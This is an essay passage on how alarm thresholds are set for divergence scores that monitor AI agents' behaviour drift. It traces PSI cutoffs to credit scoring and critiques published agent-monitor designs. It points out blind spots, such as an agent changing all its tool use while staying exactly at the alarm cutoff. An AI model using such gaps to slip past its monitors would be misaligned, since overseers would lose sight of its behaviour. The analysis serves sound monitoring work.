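# Where thresholds on behavioral divergence scores come from, and whether any are principled

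## From an agent's logs to a score and an alarm

A behavioral divergence score measures how far a system's recent behavior is from its behavior in an earlier period that the operator treats as normal. Operators compute such scores for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund. An agent's behavior can change without anyone intending it to, for example when the model's provider ships an update, a colleague edits the prompt, or customers start asking for different things. The mix of actions can then shift by a few percentage points while every request still succeeds. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* gives two examples of gradual change: a slowly rising rate of escalation to humans and a drift toward less capable tools.

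The monitor compares recent behavior (the current window) with a past stretch that the operator takes as normal (the reference window). It raises an alarm when the score passes a set value, called the cutoff or threshold.

### From log entries to shares

A divergence score starts with a log of what the agent did. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation, and its *Gen AI* document lists fields for such logs: the name of each tool the agent calls, the arguments, the result, the number of output tokens (word fragments), and an identifier for the conversation. It also lists fields for an evaluator's score and label, such as "pass" or "fail". The evaluator is often a second language model. Some agents fill in many of these fields without extra work. For example, the monitoring company Honeycomb notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,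 sets the tool name and conversation identifier itself.

The monitor turns the log into distributions by counting entries. For a field with categories, such as the tool name, it divides each category's count by the total. For a numerical field, such as response length, it first splits the range into bins and then treats each bin as a category. One agent can yield many distributions this way. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index with twelve components, including the frequency and order of tool calls and the values the agent passes to each tool.

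The score depends on which windows of data are compared. AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data for the baseline and then updating it on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It argues that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look anomalous. But a rolling baseline can hide slow drift, because if behavior changes a little each week and each week is added to the baseline, no single comparison shows a large gap. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) instead slides the current window but takes the reference distribution from a validated calibration session.

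### Four ways to measure the gap

Suppose a customer support agent has four possible actions. In the reference window, 50% of its actions are order lookups, 30% are replies to the customer, 15% are escalations to a human and 5% are refunds. In the current window, the shares are 45%, 30%, 17% and 8%.

Write qᵢ for the reference share of action i and pᵢ for its current share. The population stability index, or PSI, is

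PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

| Action | Reference q | Current p | p − q | ln(p / q) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.0053 |
| Reply | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalate | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| Refund | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.470 | 0.0141 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.0219** |

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Refunds contribute almost two thirds of the total, although lookups moved further in percentage points, because the logarithm depends on ratios, and refunds grew by 60% while lookups fell by 10%. This weighting suits an operator who worries about rare, costly actions, but it is a nuisance when a log has dozens of rare categories that fluctuate from week to week.

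PSI is the sum of two simpler quantities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the current distribution against the reference is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is the average log ratio of the two shares, weighted by how often the agent now takes each action. For the support agent, it is −0.0474 + 0 + 0.0213 + 0.0376 = 0.0115. Swapping the roles of p and q gives KL(q‖p) = 0.0104. The two values differ because each weights the ratios by a different set of shares. Their sum is the PSI of 0.0219. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* points out that PSI is the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric form of KL divergence long familiar in information theory.

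Both PSI and KL divergence can fail when a bin is empty. If the agent issued no refunds in the reference window and a few in the current one, the ratio p/q divides by zero and the score is infinite. In a simulation with automatically chosen bins, *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* could compute PSI in only 4 of 1,800 comparisons. The paper fixes this by adding one imaginary observation, spread evenly over all the bins. With a small sample, the score then depends partly on this added observation.

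The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the difficulty by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The average is above zero wherever either share is, so the measure is always finite. It is also symmetric, and *On power chi expansions of f-divergences* (2019) gives its upper bound as ln 2, or 0.693 nats, with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit and the upper bound is 1. The support agent's value is 0.0027 nats. Bhardwaj's drift score combines the base-2 version, computed over the agent's actions, with a measure of how many behavioral rules the agent is breaking.

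Total variation distance is the easiest of the four to put into words. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and for categories it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here it is 0.05, for the event "the agent escalates or refunds", which rose from 20% to 25% of actions. For numerical features, many tools also offer the Wasserstein distance, which NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* describes as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of dirt.

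### What 0.1 means on each scale

The support agent's shift has now produced scores of 0.0219, 0.0115, 0.0104, 0.0027 and 0.05. For small changes a simple rule connects all of these except the last. PSI, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence belong to one family, the f-divergences, whose members have the form

D = Σ qᵢ · f(pᵢ / qᵢ)

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. When every ratio pᵢ/qᵢ is close to 1, a Taylor expansion around 1 gives

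D ≈ ½ f″(1) · Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

The linear term drops out because both sets of shares add up to 1. The remaining term is the same sum for every measure, multiplied by a constant that depends on the curvature of f. As *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) explains, the whole family therefore gives nearby distributions the same score up to a scale factor. The curvature f″(1) is 2 for PSI, 1 for KL divergence in either direction, and ¼ for Jensen-Shannon divergence in nats, so KL divergence is about half of PSI and Jensen-Shannon divergence about one eighth. In the example, dividing the PSI of 0.0219 by 8 gives 0.0027, which is close to the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

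For larger changes, the one-eighth rule becomes an upper limit. Taneja proved in *Refinement Inequalities Among Symmetric Divergence Measures* that Jensen-Shannon divergence in nats never exceeds one eighth of PSI for any two distributions, so a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.1 requires a PSI of at least 0.8. For example, if refunds start at 5% of actions and replace lookups while nothing else changes, PSI reaches 0.1 when refunds make up about 13.5% of actions, but Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't reach 0.1 until they make up about 36%.

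Total variation distance does not follow the rule, because its generating function has a kink at 1 and so has no second-order expansion there. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) identifies it as the exception among the common measures. Halving every change in the support agent's shares cuts total variation by exactly half, to 0.025, but cuts PSI to roughly a quarter of what it was, 0.0059. The same total variation can also correspond to different PSI values. Moving ten points from lookups to either replies or refunds gives a total variation of 0.1, but PSI is 0.05 for replies and 0.13 for refunds.

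Software adds to the confusion, because much of it reports the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence under the name "Jensen-Shannon distance". The root has the advantage of obeying the triangle inequality, but it makes small values much larger. For example, the square root of 0.0027 is 0.052. The function in SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python, returns the root and lets the user choose the base of the logarithm. Nuyttens's *Source code for nannyml.drift.univariate.methods* calls that function with base 2. A user's report on GitHub describes a package whose "distance" is the divergence itself.

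| Measure | Support agent's shift | PSI that goes with a reading of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.0219 | 0.1 |
| KL divergence, current against reference | 0.0115 | about 0.2 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, nats | 0.0027 | at least 0.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, bits | 0.0039 | at least 0.55 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, natural logs | 0.052 | at least 0.08 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base-2 logs | 0.063 | at least 0.055 |
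| Total variation distance | 0.05 | no fixed value |

A cutoff copied from one scale to another can thus be off by a factor of ten or more. For example, the monitoring library described in Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift* uses the same default cutoff, 0.1, for PSI, KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon distance, Hellinger distance and Wasserstein distance. If the support agent's refunds rise to 13% and its lookups fall by the same amount, PSI is 0.09 and KL divergence is 0.05, so neither triggers an alarm. Jensen-Shannon distance is at least 0.105, so it does trigger one. The best-known cutoffs, 0.1 and 0.25 from credit scoring, apply only to PSI among the measures in the table.

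### False alarms and power

AWS recommends sending performance anomalies to automated investigation, behavioral anomalies to human review, and security-related anomalies to immediate escalation. It warns that teams who treat every anomaly as equally urgent end up ignoring the real ones. Each needless alarm from a divergence score therefore wastes someone's time and makes them trust the next alarm a little less.

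Statisticians describe this trade-off with two probabilities. Both start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that behavior has not changed, or has changed by no more than a tolerance the operator set in advance. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability of an alarm when behavior has changed by a stated amount.

A simple monitor shows how the cutoff determines both the false alarm rate and the power. It counts only refunds, in windows of 200 actions, and treats the actions as independent. At the normal refund rate of 5%, a window contains 10 refunds on average. If the alarm is set at 16 or more, the binomial distribution gives a false alarm rate of 4.4%, which is the share of windows in which an unchanged agent reaches 16. If the true refund rate rises to 8%, the agent reaches 16 in 54% of windows, which is the power against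 that change. Raising the cutoff to 20 cuts the false alarm rate to 0.3% but also cuts the power to 18%.

Power depends on the size of the change. With the cutoff at 16, the same monitor has a power of 54% against a refund rate of 8% but only 15% against a rate of 6%. A longer window improves both the false alarm rate and the power. With 2,000 actions and an alarm at 125 refunds, the false alarm rate is under 1% and the power against a rate of 8% is above 99%. The independence assumption is questionable, though, because actions within one conversation tend to be correlated. When they are, 200 actions from twenty conversations carry less information than 200 from separate ones. An analyst can use the conversation identifier in the log to count conversations instead.

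An operator can also put the cutoff on a p-value instead of the score. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis of no change, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. The rule in Seldon's *Drift Detection* is to reject that hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a chosen level α. If the test's assumptions hold, α is the false alarm rate for a single check. Evidently AI uses both kinds of rule by default. For a field with more than two categories and up to 1,000 records, it runs a chi-squared test and reports drift when the p-value is below 0.05. Above 1,000 records, it switches to Jensen-Shannon distance and the cutoff of 0.1.

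These rules address two different questions, and whoever sets a cutoff has to answer both. The first is whether chance could have produced the score. Two samples from an unchanged agent almost never match exactly, so PSI is nearly always somewhat above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of actions and categories. A PSI of 0.022 may be ordinary noise in a window of 200 actions, but it is certainly a real change in a window of a million. The second question is whether a change of this size matters. Three extra refunds per hundred actions may be negligible for a shop whose average refund is four dollars and a serious loss for an airline, even though the PSI is 0.022 for both.

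## The 0.1 and 0.25 rule from credit scoring

The best-known cutoffs for PSI come from consumer lending and have been in print since the early 1990s. A PSI below 0.1 means no real change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 means a moderate change that someone should look into, and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. The support agent's refunds have gone from 5% to 8% of its actions, but its PSI is 0.022, well below 0.1, so the rule counts this as no real change. If refunds kept growing at the expense of lookups, they would have to reach almost 20% of actions before the PSI passed 0.25.

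### Why lenders wanted an early signal

A credit scorecard is a model that gives an applicant points for characteristics such as income or age and turns the total into a probability of default. The lender finds out slowly whether those probabilities were right. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over the next twelve months. The bank must wait a year to check whether about five of them defaulted. If ten did, it has spent that year lending on estimates that were too low.

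A bank can calculate PSI as soon as people apply, without waiting for loan outcomes, because it only compares this month's applicants with the ones used to build the scorecard. In the practitioner textbook *Credit Risk Scorecards*, Siddiqi (2006) recommends making this comparison even before a new scorecard goes live, because the data behind it may be two or three years old.

PSI gives a fast but indirect signal. A change in who applies may or may not make the scorecard's forecasts worse, and PSI doesn't distinguish the two cases. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated both, with 10,000 customers each time. In one simulation, two attributes shifted substantially, with PSI values of 0.095 and 0.205, but they pushed risk in opposite directions and the average default probability barely moved, from 9.92% to 9.69%. In the other, six attributes shifted by about five percentage points each and the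 average rose to 10.67%, yet the PSI of every changed attribute stayed below 0.025. (One unchanged attribute had an infinite PSI in both runs because of an empty bin.) A reviewer who followed the bands would have investigated the first portfolio and passed the second, even though risk had risen only in the second.

Acting on an alarm is also expensive. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) point out in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* that a scorecard takes a lot of time and money to build, so lenders prefer to keep one in use for as long as it still fits. Rebuilding may not help, either. Siddiqi notes that the data for a replacement will often come from the same period as the data for the failed scorecard, in which case the lender has to adjust its expectations and approval policy instead. The three bands therefore roughly match a lender's choices, which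 are to carry on, find out why the applicants have changed, or consider a new model.

### Who first printed the numbers

Published accounts differ on where the bands came from. In 2020, du Pisanie and Visagie attributed them to Siddiqi's textbook. In 2023, du Pisanie and other co-authors attributed them to Edward Lewis's *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*, which most citations date to 1994.

Lewis has a better claim than Siddiqi to be the source of the rule. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, call the origins of PSI poorly documented. Their earliest reference for it is Lewis's book, which named the index and appeared twelve years before Siddiqi. The Housing Finance Information Network's catalogue lists the book under 1992, so its date is a little uncertain. If that printing already contained the bands, they are two years older than the usual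 citation suggests.

Lewis offered the thresholds as an example. As Potgieter and colleagues describe it, a PSI below 0.10 meant that the current applicants resembled the original ones and the lender didn't need to do anything. Between 0.10 and 0.25, the lender should look for the source of the difference. Above 0.25, either the applicants or the lender's own policies had changed substantially, and the lender might have to rebuild the model. Lewis did not state a hypothesis to test, and wrote only that a user who finds the two score distributions "close together" can be confident that the population has not changed.

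Siddiqi's version includes a formula and a table of ten score ranges. The share of applicants in the highest range has risen from 9% to 14%, and the index is 0.053, which counts as no significant change under the rule. Siddiqi neither cites a source for the bands nor derives them. The only support Siddiqi offers for the method is that the industry uses it widely, and the passage mentions a chi-square test as an alternative. Siddiqi also warns that the index is "not an end-all measure" and tells the reader to ask whether the change is temporary, how large it is and what caused it.

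### The search for a derivation

Several statisticians have since looked for a reason behind 0.1 and 0.25, and none reports finding one. Yurdakul (2018), in the doctoral dissertation *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, observes that practitioners use the benchmarks without reference to the false alarm rate or the power. Du Pisanie and Visagie write that the two values have no inherent statistical interpretation. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, say that the thresholds "were never derived from any statistical model", although their article otherwise defends PSI as a respectable quantity with roots in information theory.

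Potgieter and colleagues concluded that the bands were unlikely to correspond to something simple, such as a certain number of percentage points. They set PSI equal to each cutoff and calculated how far the individual shares could then be from their reference values. They doubted a simple link partly because a small deviation can produce a large PSI. For example, the support agent would reach a PSI of 0.25 if about 15 percentage points of its actions moved from lookups to refunds, but it would take 22 points if they moved from lookups to replies.

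The 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds look less arbitrary when a score follows a bell curve that shifts without changing its width. With many narrow bins, PSI then approaches the square of the shift measured in standard deviations. A PSI of 0.25 corresponds to a shift of exactly half a standard deviation, and 0.1 to a little under a third. This may be a coincidence, and it doesn't help with an agent's tool calls, which are categories and have no standard deviation.

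The cutoffs for information value, another credit-scoring statistic, make it seem even less likely that PSI's cutoffs were derived. Information value measures how well a characteristic separates borrowers who repay from borrowers who default. Burakov and Sudjianto show that it has the same formula as PSI, with good and bad borrowers in place of past and present applicants. Yet its usual cutoffs are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, so a value of 0.05 counts as weak predictive power when comparing good and bad borrowers, but as no change when comparing last year's applicants with this year's. Different uses can justify different cutoffs, since ignoring a weak predictor and ignoring a small shift have different consequences. But Potgieter and colleagues describe the information value cutoffs as arbitrary too.

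A recent example shows how a threshold chosen as an illustration can get reused. Du Pisanie and Visagie proposed replacing PSI with the largest relative change in any one category. They advised each lender to set its own tolerance based on business considerations, with a smaller tolerance where more money is at stake, and used 20% as an illustration. When du Pisanie and colleagues tested the measure in 2023, they repeated this advice but used 20% because the earlier example had. Lewis's numbers may well have spread in the same way, from an example that later authors found convenient.

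### From banks to general software

Folpmers (2021), in *Probability of Default*, reports that bank regulators typically do not require PSI but that many favor it, including the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Folpmers calls PSI values below 10% excellent and values above 25% poor, with a gray area in between.

The rule then passed from credit scoring to machine learning. Arize's *What Is Population Stability Index (PSI)?*, a page from a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, says that credit risk and marketing teams popularized the index and that machine-learning engineers now use it to monitor a model's inputs. It gives the same bands as a rule of thumb. Alibaba Cloud's *Population stability index (PSI)*, updated in March 2026, also gives 0.1 and 0.25. It offers a sensible reason for using an index, which is that a person can see a shift in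 a chart but an automatic monitor cannot act on a chart. It gives no comparable reason for the two cutoffs. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* keeps the lower cutoff but sets the upper one at 0.2.

The descriptions have changed along the way, even where the numbers have not.

| Source | Below 0.1 | Middle band | Upper cutoff | Above the upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
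| Lewis, as reported by Potgieter and colleagues | No action | Look for the source of the difference | 0.25 | Substantial change, perhaps a new model |
| Siddiqi | No significant change | Small change, investigate | 0.25 | Significant shift |
| Folpmers | Excellent | Gray area | 0.25 | Poor |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not significant | Noticeable change | 0.25 | Major change |
| Minitab | No label | Moderately different | 0.2 | Severely different |

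These differences can change the conclusion. In du Pisanie and colleagues' first simulation, a fifth of all customers moved from having no credit card with another provider to having one, and the PSI was 0.205. That is a small change in Siddiqi's terms, but in Minitab's the two distributions are severely different. The word "significant" can also mislead. A reader with some statistics is likely to take "no significant change" to mean that a test found nothing beyond chance, but the phrase isn't based on a statistical test.

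Of the two software vendors in the table, only Minitab discusses changing the cutoffs. It sensibly suggests that users check how well the thresholds correspond to the model's performance and adjust them if necessary. As an example, it says that larger thresholds may suit a process with hundreds of observations per period, because PSI tends to rise with sample size. This is wrong for an unchanged population, where du Pisanie and Visagie's simulations show that the PSI values produced by chance alone shrink roughly in inverse proportion to sample size.

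Some vendors are more skeptical. NannyML's *Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes the bands as a rule of thumb, not a definitive benchmark, and explains why the company had not added PSI to its own monitoring library. In its experiments, two normal distributions whose means differed by only 0.6 already exceeded the threshold for significant drift. If their standard deviation was 1, the square rule predicts this, since 0.6 squared is 0.36. NannyML thought this too sensitive. A banker may find the same cutoff too lax, because a fifth of the customers can change category during what the textbook describes as a small change.

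The 0.1 threshold is also used for measures for which Lewis never proposed it. Evidently AI, for example, uses it as a shared default across measures. Lenders' experience with PSI may be evidence for 0.1 on that measure, but it can't support the same threshold on a scale they weren't using.

### What can be said for a convention

There is a reasonable case for using this cutoff even though it has no derivation. Du Pisanie and colleagues, who criticize the bands, accept that rules of thumb have some merit, because the usual alternative, a significance test, flags almost any change when the sample is large enough. In their example, the share of men in a sample of 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, which gives a p-value of 0.15% but a PSI of only 0.0001. A fixed cutoff on the PSI ignores this change, as most bankers would want.

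PSI and its shared cutoffs are also convenient. Folpmers argues for PSI mainly because it is easy to use, since an analyst can lay out the whole calculation in a small table and explain it to a colleague. Working out a separate cutoff for each of fifty metrics takes time and some statistical skill, and without a shared cutoff, a team that has neither may end up with no monitor at all. A shared cutoff also gives teams, auditors and regulators a common vocabulary, as long as they all divide their data into categories the same way.

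A convention also helps because it is fixed before anyone sees the data. A team that chooses its cutoff after computing the score can nearly always find a value that lets it avoid an awkward investigation. This is a strong reason to commit to some cutoff in advance, but it isn't a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2.

A poor cutoff arguably does little harm if an alarm only starts an inquiry. Siddiqi's middle band is used this way, and Burakov and Sudjianto likewise advise treating a PSI alert "as a hypothesis, not a verdict". Their example is a sharp PSI spike in April 2020, when lockdowns cut one lender's volume to as few as 82 applications in a week. An analyst who checked the sample size could dismiss the alert in minutes.

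The argument has two weaknesses. First, an alarm at a bank can lead to more than a quiet inquiry. Yurdakul notes that a high PSI can lead to an audit by the Federal Reserve, and a PSI in the top band is treated as a reason to rebuild the model. Second, and more importantly, the argument covers only false alarms. When the score stays below the cutoff, the operator is reassured and no inquiry starts. If the support agent's refunds rose from 5% to 12% of actions at the expense of lookups, PSI would be 0.07, which counts as no significant change under the rule. Missing that change would harm a shop that pays for every one of those refunds.

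### The 5% level and Shewhart's limits

Software often places the PSI bands next to an older statistical convention of the same kind, the 0.05 significance level. Ketchbrook Analytics' *Ongoing Monitoring*, a guide to a scorecard package that follows the second edition of Siddiqi's book, compares 200 new loans with 1,000 old ones. It reports a PSI of 0.1, which it treats as a small change that someone should investigate. It then runs a chi-squared test, gets a p-value of 0.004, which is below the 0.05 level, and concludes that the lender should explore changing the model. The first conclusion depends on rounding, because the counts printed in the guide give a PSI of 0.0955, which belongs in the "no significant change" band.

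The 5% level owes its popularity largely to the statistician Ronald Fisher. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), he noted that one observation in twenty on a bell curve lies more than 1.96, or nearly two, standard deviations from the mean, and he thought this a convenient place to draw the line. A year later, he wrote that anyone who found one in twenty too lenient could use one in fifty or one in a hundred. He regarded an effect as established only when well-designed experiments rarely failed to reach the chosen level, so a single result below 5% was not enough.

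Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave a more practical reason for a different threshold, three standard deviations. A Shewhart control chart plots a measurement from a production line over time and signals trouble when a point falls more than three standard deviations from the average. *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) defends this threshold on grounds of cost. Engineers look for faults that don't exist if the limits are too narrow and miss real ones if the limits are too wide, and experience suggested that three was an economical compromise. The choice did not require the measurements to follow a bell curve. If they do, about 1 point in 370 falls outside the limits by chance. For any distribution, Chebyshev's inequality keeps the share to at most one in nine.

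Shewhart's three is therefore also a convention, but it came from experience with the costs of both kinds of error in manufacturing. Someone who runs a customer support agent can ask whether those costs are similar in their own business. They can't check Lewis's numbers this way, because nobody has recorded which costs or errors those numbers were meant to balance.

The conventions also differ in what they hold constant. The 5% level fixes the false alarm rate, and Shewhart's limits fix a multiple of the ordinary variation, so both cutoffs move closer to the normal rate as the window grows. The PSI bands fix the score itself, whatever the window size. The table applies each rule to the support agent's refunds, which normally make up 5% of its actions. It covers only increases, with actions treated as independent and any extra refunds replacing lookups.

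| Rule | Refunds needed for an alarm in 200 actions | Refunds needed for an alarm in 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% significance level | 16 (8.0%) | 117 (5.9%) |
| Three standard deviations | 20 (10.0%) | 130 (6.5%) |
| PSI of 0.1 | 27 (13.5%) | 270 (13.5%) |
| PSI of 0.25 | 40 (20.0%) | 393 (19.7%) |

The three-sigma limit and the lower PSI cutoff are fairly close with 200 actions but far apart with 2,000. If the agent's refund rate doubles to 10%, it issues about 200 refunds in 2,000 actions. That is ten standard deviations above normal, but the PSI is 0.04, below the 0.1 cutoff.

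## Cutoffs in monitors built for AI agents

Recent proposals for monitoring AI agents mostly don't use Lewis's bands. In *Agent Drift* (January 2026), Abhishek Rath lists PSI among the standard tools for monitoring machine-learning models, but considers those tools a poor fit for agents because an agent's behavior has many dimensions and there is often no correct answer to check it against. Rath and another independent researcher, Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, have each built new scores, and each score needs its own cutoff. Their published cutoffs include 0.75, 0.90 and 0.877, none of which comes with a derivation that a reader can follow.

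### The Agent Stability Index

Rath's index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. It combines twelve measures in four groups of three. The measures within a group count equally, and each group has a fixed weight.

| Group | Weight | What the three measures track |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, similarity of reasoning steps, calibration of confidence |
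| Tool usage | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, the values passed to them |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement, messages per handoff, adherence to roles |
| Behavioral boundaries | 0.20 | Response length, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

The monitor compares each workflow with its own first 20 interactions. It computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

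Rath gives no reason for the 0.75 cutoff or for the weights, and the paper's results use other cutoffs. "Detectable" drift begins below 0.85, a level that the simulated agents reached after a median of 73 interactions. A catalogue of 342 drift cases instead defines drift as an index below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions. The choice matters in practice because an index takes about 90 interactions to fall from 0.85 to 0.70 at the simulated agents' initial rate of decline (0.08 points per 50 interactions), and the median workflow has only 127 interactions.

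The weights also make the cutoff better at detecting a general decline than a drastic change in one kind of behavior, such as a support agent that starts refunding everybody. If an agent starts using entirely different tools, in a different order and with different inputs, so that all three tool measures fall to zero while everything else stays perfect, the index is exactly 0.75. This does not trigger the alarm, because the rule requires a value below 0.75. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", yet if that measure alone fell to zero, the index would lose only 0.067. A loss of slightly more than 0.25 in every measure does trigger the alarm.

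Rath scales each measure to the range from 0 to 1 before combining them but doesn't explain how. The measure for tool choice is a chi-squared statistic and the one for tool inputs is a KL divergence, and neither has an upper limit. An implementer therefore has to choose which KL divergence counts as 0.5, and that choice can change the index as much as the weights do. Two teams could follow the paper faithfully, apply the same 0.75 cutoff and get different alarms from the same log.

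Waiting for three low windows is a sensible precaution against a single bad one, but its effect depends on how far the window moves each time, which Rath doesn't specify. If the windows don't overlap, the rule needs at least 150 interactions, more than the median workflow contains. If the window advances one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows share 48 interactions, so the third low reading adds little information. The baseline is also short, so an agent that issues refunds in 5% of its actions has a 36% chance of issuing none in its first 20, and the 50-interaction windows add their own noise.

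The results come from 847 simulated workflows, 412 in business automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. Rath modeled them on the behavior of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. How fast the agents drift and how much damage this does therefore depend on Rath's assumptions.

Even at face value, the simulation results give no reason to prefer 0.75 to nearby cutoffs. Agents with an index above 0.85 completed 87.3% of their tasks and agents below 0.70 completed 50.6%, but this comparison omits the range between them, which contains the cutoff. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task, partly because the intervention rate is one of the twelve measures in the index. In a test of countermeasures, such as adding examples of early behavior to the prompt, the average index of untreated agents fell from 0.94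 to 0.67 over 200 interactions, while the average for agents with all the countermeasures ended at 0.89. Any cutoff between 0.70 and 0.85 would have separated the two final averages.

### A drift score made of broken rules and divergence

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, from February 2026, Bhardwaj takes a different approach and starts from a written list of rules for the agent, called a contract. The agent must never break a hard rule, such as a ban on revealing personal data. It may briefly break a soft rule, such as one about professional tone, if it recovers within a set number of steps. The drift score at time t is

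D(t) = w₁ · (weighted share of rules broken) + w₂ · JS(current actions, reference actions)

The two weights add up to 1 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is in bits, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Operators choose the weights, and Bhardwaj recommends giving the rules the larger one.

A single cutoff on D(t) has to cover changes that add very different amounts to the score. Suppose the support agent's contract has ten equally important rules, and the operator gives broken rules a weight of 0.7 and shifts in the agent's actions a weight of 0.3. One broken rule adds 0.07 to the score. The shift in the running example, where refunds rise from 5% to 8% of actions, has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0039 bits and adds about 0.001. If the agent did nothing but issue refunds, the divergence would be 0.855 bits and would add 0.26, about as much as three or four broken rules.

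Bhardwaj proposes two alert levels. Drift below the lower one is negligible. The operator should check more often when drift is between the two, and intervene when it is above the upper one. The paper describes both levels as "deployment-specific and empirically calibrated" and adds that companies typically use "low single-digit and mid-range values". Since the score cannot exceed 1, "single-digit" presumably refers to percentages. Leaving the levels to each operator is reasonable, but the paper doesn't explain how to calibrate them or give an example.

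The experiments used a specific alert threshold, which Bhardwaj calls "pre-registered", meaning fixed before the experiments began. They covered 1,980 sessions in which language models acted as financial advisers. The highest drift in the longest sessions was 0.264, which Bhardwaj reports was well below the threshold. The paper doesn't give the threshold's value, but refers readers to supplementary material for it. The web page for AgentAssert, the software that implements the contracts, doesn't show a default either. Readers can therefore infer only that the threshold was above 0.264, and they can't check that it stayed fixed.

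The results also provide little evidence about divergence, because the Jensen-Shannon term made no visible difference to average drift in the main experiment. For each of the seven models, average drift equals, within rounding, one minus the average of its compliance rates for hard and soft rules. Mistral Large 3, for example, complied with 88.2% of hard rules and 81.0% of soft ones, an average shortfall of 15.4%, and its drift was 0.154.

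Bhardwaj sees evidence for the divergence term in another experiment, where removing every rule from the contract left the drift score unchanged. GPT-5.2 scored 0.084 both with and without rules. But 0.084 is also GPT-5.2's average shortfall in compliance under the full contract. With no rules to break, the score should have consisted of divergence alone, and it would be a strange coincidence if divergence alone matched the earlier score for each of the four models tested. These data are therefore no basis for choosing a cutoff for Jensen-Shannon divergence. They also don't show whether a rise in divergence gives early warning of broken rules, as Bhardwaj intends.

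### Where drift settles and how much is acceptable

The central theorem of *Agent Behavioral Contracts* predicts the level at which an agent's drift will settle. It assumes that a constant push α raises drift, for instance because old messages fill up the agent's context. Corrections pull drift back down at a rate of γ times its current level, so the pull gets stronger as drift grows. Random variation of size σ moves it in both directions. In symbols,

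dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

where W is a continuous random walk. Drift tends to rise while α is larger than γD and to fall while it is smaller. On average, it settles where the two balance, at D = α/γ. With a push of 0.02 per turn and a correction rate of 0.1, the settling level is 0.2.

This is a forecast, and using it as a cutoff would be a mistake. If a model update makes the agent less reliable and doubles the push to 0.04, the drift predicted by the theorem doubles to 0.4. That prediction may be accurate, but an operator who had set the cutoff at the predicted level would have to double it just when the agent got worse. Whether a drift of 0.2 is acceptable depends on its cause. A support agent might have that score because its tone is too casual or because it has started sending refunds to the wrong people, and α/γ is the same in both cases.

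Bhardwaj's condition for bounded drift, that γ be larger than α, doesn't help with this question. It only keeps the average below 1, and the score can't exceed 1 anyway.

The theorem does include a design rule that takes an acceptable level into account. The operator chooses a maximum drift, D_max, and a small probability ε of exceeding it. Once drift has settled, it stays below the maximum with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

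α/γ + σ · √(ln(1/ε) / γ) ≤ D_max

If α and σ are both 0.02, keeping the chance of exceeding a maximum of 0.25 to 1% requires a correction rate of about 0.15. If the model fits the agent, this calculation is useful because it turns a tolerance into a requirement for the correction mechanism. But the operator has to get the tolerance from somewhere else.

The same inequality could also produce a cutoff based on chance variation. With a correction rate of 0.1, the left side comes to 0.34, so an agent that behaves as usual would spend at most 1% of its time above 0.34. Much like Shewhart's limits, an alarm at that level would detect departures from the agent's own habits, whether or not those habits are good. Bhardwaj doesn't set the alert levels this way.

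Such a cutoff would only be as good as the drift model, and the evidence for that model is weak. Bhardwaj ran four language models in twelve-turn sessions and fitted the equation to their average drift.

| Model | Highest observed drift | Fitted settling level, α/γ | Fitted correction rate, γ | Success rate of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.169 | 0.500 | 0.02 | 100% |
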